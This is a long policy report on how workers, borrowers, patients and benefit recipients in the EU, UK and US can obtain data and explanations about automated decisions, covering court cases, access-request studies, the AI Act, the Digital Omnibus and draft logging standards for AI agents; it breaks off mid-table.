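Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that six Uber drivers sought their personal data and an account of how Uber's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar claim that also covered the profiles and fraud scores the company kept on them. In 2021 a lower court gave the drivers only part of what they wanted, but it rejected the companies' argument that they were abusing data protection law by using it to build a case about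 their working conditions.

The Court of Appeal upheld much more of the drivers' claims. It ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions, namely which factors counted and how. The drivers did not get source code, which they had not needed. The court held that trade secrecy did not justify a blanket refusal, given the decisions' effect on the drivers' income.

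In the third case, four Uber drivers had lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for fraud. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said a specialist team in Kraków had examined each flag, and two of its members had to agree before an account was closed. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court held that Uber had to prove the review was real because Uber, unlike the drivers, knew how its reviewers worked.

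Uber failed to prove meaningful human involvement in the deactivation of three of the four drivers. Turki reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side and had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the software's conclusions. The court regarded the reviewers' involvement as little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and Uber had to explain the basis of the deactivations. Later in 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not explained enough to two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

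In Amsterdam a missing record counted against the institution, whereas in Michigan MiDAS claimants who did not answer a questionnaire lost by default. The Amsterdam drivers still needed about three years, a union and several lawyers to obtain an explanation, which does not by itself get a driver reinstated.

### What requests yield in practice

Few people who use the right of access go to court, so the results of ordinary requests matter more than court rulings. The best evidence comes from a project that ran in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain from October 2023 to September 2025. *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer, 2025) compares what happened when researchers helped food couriers and ride-hailing drivers ask platforms for their data and for information on automated decisions. The workers had templates, workshops and often a union's help, so this is close to a best case.

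| Country | Requests submitted | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | At least 16, from couriers | 10 datasets |
| Belgium | 9 | 9 datasets |
| France | Total not given | 75 datasets given to the researchers, 61 of them from Uber drivers |
| Poland | 12 | 9 datasets given to the researchers |
| Spain | 35, or 32 by another count in the same report | 10 replies |

Many workers never made a request. In all five countries, some feared that the platform would treat a request as hostile and close their account or quietly send them worse jobs. Requests cannot be anonymous, and most of these workers were self-employed with no guaranteed income. Some couriers in France and Brussels were undocumented migrants working on someone else's account, so an identity check was itself a risk. No research team found direct evidence of retaliation. One French Uber driver noticed that his work dropped after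 his request, but one driver's impression is weak evidence. Fear still deterred people, and those who did ask tended to be works council members, people who had already left, or people whose accounts the platform had already closed.

Requesters also faced practical obstacles. Some online forms limited the number of words or refused attachments. In Belgium, Uber emailed workers asking them to confirm requests they had already made, and several misunderstood the message and received nothing. One company took the full three months to reply, then sent a download link that soon expired. In Spain, the team gave up on individual requests and instead collected signed forms and sent them to the companies by certified mail, but most went unanswered.

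The data that platforms did send varied widely. Uber and Just Eat sent spreadsheets. Foodora in Austria and Glovo in Spain sent PDF files whose tables could run to hundreds of pages, so couriers had to look in two distant places to match a location to a time. Foodora's files included the courier's position every thirty seconds for more than six months. Uber's reply in Belgium had no location data, although a ride-hailing company can hardly operate without it. Austrian workers received more data after complaining to the data protection authority that their replies lacked relevant information. Workers for the Polish platform Pyszne.pl found in their files a performance indicator that the company had told them it did not calculate.

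The platforms disclosed least about automated decisions. Lieferando in Austria and every platform in Belgium and France ignored the question. Foodora, Glovo and Just Eat in Spain admitted to using algorithms, for example to assign deliveries, but said Article 22 did not apply because people took the final decisions or because the decisions were not significant. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer find it hard to believe that staff review the hundreds or thousands of matching and pricing decisions a platform makes each day. Uber and Bolt in Austria named some variables, such as time and distance, then mentioned "dynamic adjustments" to fares without explaining how these worked. Wolt was the exception, pointing to a published report that lists the four factors that determine who gets an order: availability, location, vehicle and special capabilities.

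Some of these replies came before Dun & Bradstreet and some after, and a platform that sent them today would have a weaker legal position. The requests still helped some workers. A French driver whose account had been closed for a year and ten months, over what he called a slander, got it back after a trade unionist helped him make a request. Some Belgian couriers also regained their accounts after filing one, and French workers have used customer reviews from their own files to rebut accusations of unprofessional conduct. The report does not establish that the data itself persuaded the platform in each case. A formal request may simply have made somebody look at the file, which would count as success under Huang and Grote's lower standard, enough for a review.

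### The AI Act: a duty to tell and a right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, adds two rights that do not require a decision to be solely automated. They apply to the uses the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including recruiting and managing workers, judging whether people qualify for public benefits, and assessing creditworthiness.

Article 26(11) requires an institution that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people to tell them so. Police and other law enforcement bodies instead follow the disclosure rules in the EU's law enforcement data directive. Article 86 also lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers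 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, so a Nemo-style sign-off would not remove it if the use were on the list.

The list leaves out many of the cases in the preceding sections. It covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not expressly cover the refusal of a claim. It does not cover motor and household insurance, content moderation or charges for a scratched wheel. It includes credit scoring but not systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act's definition of AI is also meant to exclude software that only carries out rules people have written, so a European MiDAS might not be covered even though benefit decisions are on the list. Article 86 does not apply to critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only where other EU law does not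 already provide the same right. The Act's logging duties mainly serve companies and regulators, and do not by themselves entitle the affected person to a copy of the logs.

These provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to amend the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the right under Article 26(11) among those postponed to a fixed date. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

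Article 86 formally keeps its original start date, because the postponement concerns a different chapter of the Act, the one that classifies systems as high-risk and sets out what their makers and users must do. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not take effect until the end of 2027. An institution could reasonably argue that it need not give an explanation until then.

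### Platform workers

The EU has gone beyond both laws for platform workers. The European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* in October 2024. Its recitals describe much the same problem as the GDPoweR couriers did. People often do not know the reasons for decisions that automated systems take or support, and cannot get an explanation, discuss the decision with a human contact or contest it.

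This Platform Work Directive avoids the dispute about sole automation by covering decisions that software takes or merely supports. Its protections on data and algorithms extend to self-employed workers as well as employees. Platforms must:

- tell workers which automated systems they use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment;
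- leave any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account to a human being;
- give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect;
- answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights or pay compensation.

The directive also requires member states to let courts order platforms to disclose evidence, including relevant confidential information. Together, these rules give workers much of what the Uber drivers spent three years litigating over, and platforms must provide written reasons without being asked. Some of the review rights do not apply to workers who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms.

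A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary legislation. When the GDPoweR researchers finished in September 2025, none of the five countries they studied had done so. Two days before the deadline, in *EU* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still urging member states to adopt it. A worker in a country that is late generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so for now she has to rely on the GDPR.

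### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The hire-car customer lives in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Companies may now fully automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds available for other uses of data, including their own legitimate interests. The older, stricter conditions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

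In exchange, the institution must provide safeguards by giving the person information about the decision, letting her make representations, and enabling her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a wholly automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which puts into statute roughly what the Amsterdam court required of Uber. If a £380 charge counts as significant, the firm's two-line notice probably breaks these rules, because it gives her no way to reach a person. It is arguable whether the charge counts, because the sum matters to many people but the law is aimed at effects comparable to a refused loan.

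An institution now has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for her data, a limit that British courts and the regulator had already recognised. The firm might therefore argue that searching the vendor's logs over one wheel is disproportionate. But a judge in a dispute about access can now inspect the withheld material without first showing it to her, much as the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet. British courts may take that ruling and SCHUFA into account but are not bound by them.

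### The proposal to narrow access

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI became the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The rest, often called the Data Omnibus, would alter the GDPR and is still before the legislature. Two of its proposed changes directly concern contesting decisions.

At present an institution may refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under the Commission's text, a request for access could also be excessive if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The institution would need only reasonable grounds for believing a request excessive. The Commission had in mind people who provoke a refusal to demand compensation, or who offer to drop a request in exchange for money.

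In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, asked for his data thirteen days later, and claimed €1,000 when the firm refused. The firm cited reports that he did this habitually. The Court held that even a first request can be abusive, but the company must prove that the person made it to artificially create grounds for a claim, rather than to learn how the company used his data and check that this was lawful.

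The judgment weakens the case for new wording, since companies can already refuse requests like this one. It does not affect the patient who wanted his dental records to sue his dentist. The Commission's phrase about other purposes could cover him, or the hire-car customer who wants her photographs to recover £380, depending on how much weight a court gives to the word "abuses". If the word carries its ordinary meaning, seeking evidence for an honest dispute is not abuse. But the customer would have to go to court to establish that, and the hearing would cost more than £380.

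The other change concerns Article 22. An institution that relies on a contract to justify an automated decision must currently show that automation is necessary for that contract, and it counts against the institution if a human could decide just as well. The Commission's text would allow automation even if a person could have made the decision. It would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

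The European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of the European trade unions, tested both changes in a study published in November 2026. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec took four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement by a regulator or a successful claim, including the Uber and Ola cases, and asked how each would have gone under the Commission's text. According to Turki's summary, the platforms could have answered the drivers' data requests by arguing that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. In the deactivation case, Uber could have said that automated fraud detection was necessary to its contract with the drivers even if staff could have done the job. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that workers would have to draft narrower requests, fight refusals and find lawyers to obtain what their employer already holds.

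That is a legal prediction from an institute with a side in the argument, and it rests on four cases that workers won, where a change in the law could only make the outcome worse. The conclusion about access is still plausible, because the platforms raised an abuse argument in Amsterdam and lost. The conclusion about Article 22 seems to me less damaging than it first appears, because the drivers' strongest point was that Uber had neither heard them nor shown that anyone had really reviewed the flags, and the Commission would keep the right to a hearing.

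The Commission presents the package as simplification that will make European companies more competitive, and estimates that it will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It gives that estimate for the whole package, so the savings from refusing more access requests can't be worked out from it. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, the Commission maintains that it does not intend to weaken protections. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, which could have tested this. In *Beyond Simplification* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the changes go well beyond procedure and lower protection.

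A Council draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states could not agree on a text in June, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the item came off the agenda of their ambassadors' meeting. They settled their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

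The October position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. This affects access because people can request only data that count as personal. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* also describes new provisions on AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention access requests or Article 22. The public summaries therefore don't show whether the Council's earlier deletion survived or what became of the abuse clause.

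The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, but its industry and civil liberties committees have produced a draft report, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Until they produce a law, companies have to answer access requests under the existing rules.

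## Notices, case files and court disclosure in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right of access. What an American can obtain depends on who made the decision and what it was about. A borrower refused credit gets reasons, a patient refused coverage can get a file, and someone whose benefits a state agency has cut can invoke the Constitution. A customer billed by Hertz for a scuffed wheel has none of these rights. She can dispute the charge with her card issuer, and some states, such as California, have privacy laws that include a right of access. In other states, she may have to sue to see the firm's records.

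### Reasons in a credit notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a low score does not count as a reason. The lender must name the factors it used, so if its scoring model penalised an old car, the notice must mention the car's age, even if that seems odd to the applicant.

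The reasons can still be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank overstated her debts, might read "excessive obligations in relation to income" on an American notice. She would know which input to check, but not what ratio the bank used, how the model weighed it or what the cut-off was. Regulation B requires the lender to keep, for 25 months, the information it used, but does not entitle her to a copy.

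If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her further rights. The notice must name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score the lender used. She has 60 days after receiving it to ask the bureau for a free copy of her report, and she can dispute any mistake in the report. These rights cover data from the bureau but not data the lender collected itself, such as her spending on its own card.

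The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it rejected the defence that a model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that is not the real reason. A lender that lowers a credit limit because of where a customer shops should describe that spending, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

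In May 2025, under new leadership, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and lenders now have less reason to expect it to enforce strict readings of the notice rules. But the bureau's circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and a refused applicant can sue a lender that violates it.

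An AI agent would make that duty harder to meet, because the lender would need the record of the agent's run to find out which factor decided the result. The applicant has no right under these rules to see that record.

### The claim file in health insurance

Members of health plans can get much more. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most job-based plans, and Labor Department rules under it require plans to state in a refusal notice the specific reason and the plan provision behind it. The plan must also supply any internal guideline it relied on, or offer to send it free. The member can then request free copies of everything relevant to her claim, known as the claim file. The Affordable Care Act extended these protections to people who buy their own insurance.

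The definition of "relevant" covers anything the plan relied on, and anything it considered or generated in the course of deciding, whether or not it relied on it. If an insurer's agent refused a claim, the documents it retrieved, its intermediate statements, any score and the coverage rule it applied would all seem to meet that definition. The source code and the language model's weights would not, because the agent uses them but does not generate them.

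No court or regulator appears to have settled whether this reading is right. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that the Labor Department has not yet interpreted what ERISA's "full and fair" review standard means when a plan uses AI. An insurer could argue that a vendor's log is a technical record and not part of the claim. The member would find it hard to object, because she cannot tell what is missing from a file the insurer put together. The rules also set no specific deadline for sending the file, though she normally has 180 days to appeal.

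People can also request records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It entitles them to the records a health plan uses to make decisions about them, including claims records, normally within 30 days. The plan may charge for the cost of copying.

The newer rules on AI mostly govern who makes the decision. Medicare Advantage rules from 2023, with further guidance in 2024, bar insurers from judging medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April, according to KFF figures cited by Digital Health Insights (2026). Illinois requires a clinician to make the decision to refuse coverage, and Alabama requires insurers to base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own history. An Iowa law in force since July allows AI to do the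 initial review but not to be the sole basis for a refusal (Becker's Payer Issues, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026).

A patient in Iowa, like the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, cannot see whether anyone actually reviewed her case. Utah requires insurers to tell members that they use AI, which helps members know what to ask for. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's automated system at any time, but patients may not. None of the protections KFF lists would give patients the software's output in their cases.

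State laws also leave out many people. Most workers with job-based insurance belong to plans that their employers fund themselves, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law, though the claim-file right still applies to them. Many of the state laws cover only judgements of medical necessity, so they may not apply when a plan refuses a treatment that it excludes altogether.

Regulators can act when individual members do not. KFF describes a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that allegedly used an automated process to deny claims in bulk without assessing each one. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the people affected. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the same rules would cover an AI agent that denied claims this way.

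### Constitutional due process: Idaho and Houston

Public bodies have a further duty because the Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop welfare payments without first giving recipients a hearing. Bellovin's *Contestability* notes that the Court relied on the principle that when a decision depends on facts, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against Michigan on due process grounds after a database that used no AI wrongly listed Walter Barry as a wanted felon and the state refused him assistance.

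The leading case on a secret formula comes from Idaho, where the state's Medicaid programme pays for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. The programme sets a yearly budget for each person. Officials assessed the person's needs, and a formula turned the assessment into a sum of money. In 2012 a group of recipients sued. Their complaint, which Courthouse News Service reproduced in part, alleged that the state had cut budgets by as much as 42 per cent without explanation. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the recipients.

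The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the state to release the documents it had used to calculate the budgets, and rejected the state's standard notice. The notice gave people their new budget without explaining the reduction, so they could not challenge it effectively. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015. By then the injunction had stopped the cuts and made the formulas public.

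Disclosure allowed outside experts to examine the formula, and they found that the state had built it from poor data after discarding most of its historical records as unusable. In March 2016 the district court struck down the budget tool itself. The class had about 4,000 members, and the injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year, as the ACLU announced in *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

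Idaho moved to another assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, and the dispute resumed, this time over the scale's manual, which a private association owns. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reported that the state had to give the manual to anyone who asked for it in a budget appeal or find another supplier. The ruling binds only Idaho, although 20 states and the District of Columbia used the same scale, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023).

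The Houston teachers who challenged their performance scores never saw the formula. The school district used a system from the software company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but not enough to recalculate the scores. The district did not check them. It was also reluctant to correct a mistake, because the system compared teachers with one another and changing one score could alter others.

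In May 2017 a federal judge in Houston dismissed most of the teachers' claims but let their due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that a typing error or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and no teacher could find out. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but wrote that if the secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the remedy was to end the policy. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on a score they could not independently test, and paid $237,000 towards their legal costs.

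Recipients in Idaho obtained the formula and could challenge it. The Houston teachers could not see the formula used to score them, but the district promised to stop relying on it. Although that promise protected their jobs, nobody could tell whose scores had been wrong. An agency that uses a language-model agent has no formula to publish, so to explain a cut in someone's budget it would have to produce the agent's instructions and a record of its run on that person's case.

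People can also defeat a system in court without seeing any of it. In an Arkansas case about home care for disabled people, cited by Bellovin, the state supreme court held in 2017 that the welfare department had not given the public proper notice before adopting a new way of allocating hours of care. The ruling did not depend on an error in anyone's assessment.

White House guidance from March 2024 also required federal agencies to offer human review of harmful AI decisions where practicable, and the memo that replaced it in April 2025 keeps a similar requirement for "high-impact" AI. Neither memo creates a right that a person can enforce in court.

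### Disclosure in a lawsuit: nH Predict

Private companies have no constitutional duty to explain their decisions, but once a lawsuit survives its early stages, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The suit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict shows that discovery can yield a lot of information, but slowly.

nH Predict is a scoring model. According to the complaint, it compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much nursing care she should need after a hospital stay. Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, set out the allegations when lawyers filed the suit in November 2023 for the estates of two patients. They alleged that UnitedHealth ended payment when the model predicted that care should end, whatever the patient's doctors thought. Gene Lokken,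 who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, lost several appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year until he died.

The complaint alleges that the model has a 90 per cent error rate, but that figure is the share of appeals that patients won, and the complaint estimates that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A spokesman said the tool guides families and care providers on what help a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

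In the first major ruling, the judge found that federal law displaced several of the claims but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did. The company asked to limit the first stage of discovery to the named patients, but the court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

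The two sides then disputed individual documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, divided them as follows.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of those who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
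| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing care since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where it does not use the model |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the people who recommend care after a hospital stay | Disciplinary records of all other employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth, the model's maker, for this kind of care, and on projected savings | Its general revenue and profits |
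| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of staff involved in 300 patients' cases | The same details for everyone else, which would cover thousands of staff |

The judge excluded the data and rules because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs can still learn whether UnitedHealth meant the model to replace doctors' judgement and whether it punished staff who departed from the prediction. They may also find studies of the model's accuracy, because the order covers all documents that analyse or discuss it. But they cannot rebuild the calculation that produced Lokken's date, which patients would need to do to prove the prediction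 about them wrong.

Anyone who requests documents must first show that the documents are relevant, which is difficult when the other side has them all. In the UnitedHealth case, a Senate inquiry helped. It found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, and the judge cited this finding to justify disclosure of documents going back to 2017.

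The judge gave UnitedHealth 21 days. The company could not meet the deadline, and the plaintiffs did not oppose an extension, according to the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* put the volume at tens of thousands of documents. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the model or a person had refused Lokken's care.

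Few people can bring a case this large alone, because the expert evidence would cost more than most claims are worth. Many American consumer contracts also require private arbitration, which usually allows less disclosure and often rules out class actions. A renter with a $440 bill is unlikely to reach the stage where Hertz would have to produce its scanner's records.

### Public-records requests: WISeR

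The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, even without a personal stake in them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used it to investigate WISeR, a pilot in which private companies use AI to review requests for care in traditional Medicare. EFF sent its *FOIA Request* (2026) to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, on 29 January. According to Courthouse News Service (2026), EFF claims that the agency missed two deadlines. The group sued on 25 March.

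In September EFF (2026) published about 1,000 pages, which confirm that the companies earn money from requests they refuse, unless the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores cut a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10 per cent. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These counts do not show how many refusals were wrong. According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days, against a target of three.

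Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages of records on 27 October. The pages include CMS's letters to four of the six companies, which Hanson (2026) describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Several of the letters concern the notices that patients and doctors need before they can contest a decision. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. In Washington, providers complained that Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions".

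Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a hurried start and said the faults had not affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

The records contain much less about the software. EFF had asked for any tests of its accuracy, bias or tendency to invent facts, but the EFF page listing the released documents includes no results of such tests. The page does list contracts, audit procedures, and applications from 66 companies that wanted to take part. FOIA allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and other people's medical details, so a patient could not use it to get comparable cases. She could request records about herself under the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies.

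EFF's work provides evidence of a pattern. A doctor in Washington who appeals a refusal by Virtix can now cite the agency's own doubts about the company. By Huang and Grote's standards, those doubts could be enough to trigger a review, but they would not prove that the refusal was wrong in this patient's case. FOIA covers the records of private companies such as insurers and car-hire firms only if the companies have sent them to the government.

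The WISeR pilot may not last. A Senate attempt to repeal it failed in July by 46 votes to 50. Hanson reports that the stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to halt it.

### Colorado, California and the federal effort to override the states

Two states have tried to give people rights against automated decisions across several sectors. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required institutions to tell people the main reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the legislature repealed and re-enacted the framework in the second quarter of 2026. The 2024 text is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what a refused applicant in Colorado can demand.

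California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. People will be able to ask a business how the technology works and how it used the output in their case. They already have a right to a copy of their data. Businesses need not reveal trade secrets. The rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so disputes are likely over whether human review was more than a formality, as happened in Europe. The final definition of a significant decision leaves out insurance, and a charge for a damaged wheel does not fit any of the categories.

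Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A rejected applicant has no automatic right to see the data, but it should still exist if she sues.

The Trump administration wants to override at least some state AI laws. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state regulation in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Manatt Health thinks the order probably contributed to a lawsuit over Colorado's act. The order also told the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws, but the department had not published its evaluation when Manatt Health wrote. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot itself cancel a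 state law.

In 2026 the administration recommended that Congress pass national standards overriding "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF considers it unclear whether a state law on AI in insurance claims would be overridden. The rights to notice and claim files would remain either way because they come from federal law, and the strongest of them predate the AI debate.

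### The routes compared

| Route | Who holds the records | Cost to the person | Delay | What it yields about the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit notice | Lender | Free | 30 days | Names of the main inputs, but usually not their values, the weights or the cut-off |
| Credit report | Credit bureau | Free for 60 days after a refusal | Days to weeks | The bureau's input data, which she can dispute |
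| Health claim file | Insurer or employer's plan, and their contractors | Free | No specific deadline | The evidence and coverage rule, and arguably all output generated for the claim, but not source code |
| Due process suit | Public body and its supplier | High, so a charity or union usually pays | Three years to the appeal ruling in Idaho, three and a half to the settlement in Houston | The formula in Idaho. In Houston, no formula, but an end to dismissals based on untestable scores |
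| Discovery | Company being sued | High, usually met by lawyers in a class action | 28 months from filing to the main order on nH Predict | Documents on design, use and oversight, but not the data, rules or source code |
| Public-records request | Government agency | Low, unless the agency has to be sued | Seven months to EFF's first large release on WISeR | Contracts, complaints and refusal counts, but no individual's decision and little on the AI |
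| California's automated-decision rules | Business | Free | Generally 45 days, once the rules bind the business | How the technology works and how the business used its output, minus trade secrets |

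## What an agent's log records, and whether it is complete

Some of the rights described so far, such as the American right to a claim file and the European right to learn the procedure a company actually applied, could give people access to an agent's intermediate steps. These rights are of little use if nobody recorded those steps or if entries have gone missing. The vendor in the hire-car case logs every tool call only because it chose to build its software that way. Lawmakers and engineers are now writing rules on what such logs should contain, mostly with auditors and security teams in mind.

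### Logging rules and drafts

The EU's AI Act, the main law on the subject, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The makers of these systems and the institutions that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19(1) and 26(6)). Under Article 12, the logs are for spotting risks, monitoring the product after its release and overseeing its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For a system that assesses benefit claims, the Act does not list the events to record.

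Surapani and colleagues add that a system used for a purpose listed in the Act isn't automatically high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a person and don't materially influence the outcome. An institution might therefore claim that its agent only assembles files for staff and needs no log. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that assesses someone's finances or conduct usually does.

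Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, was "under approval" in late September. The European standard may matter more, because the law presumes that a company complies with the Act if it follows a European standard that the Commission has endorsed for that purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, surveyed the current drafts but could not read either of these. A person whose insurance claim was refused would have the same difficulty if she wanted to know what her insurer's log should contain.

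More is public at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its most advanced text on agents is AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, which describes how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission for its actions. AIMS grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft that Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho published in their own names in February. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that existing standards already cover most of what agents need and only have to be fitted together.

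AIMS sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. According to Zhao, they include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A record that met the minimum could therefore show that the hire-car agent called a payment service, but not how much it charged or to which card.

Two other drafts come from individuals and have no IETF endorsement. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format, and *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each decision to let a program use a tool. The IETF is also setting up a working group, and the proposal for it, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists questions such as who initiated an action and under what authority. An IETF draft architecture for this work would link a user's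 intent, the delegation of authority, the permission and the execution in one set of records.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts, but neither is about logs. AI 300-1 offers templates for documenting datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work, so it has no field for an approval step. AI 200-2 covers how to evaluate AI systems.

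| Document | Status | What a record must contain | Stated reader or purpose |
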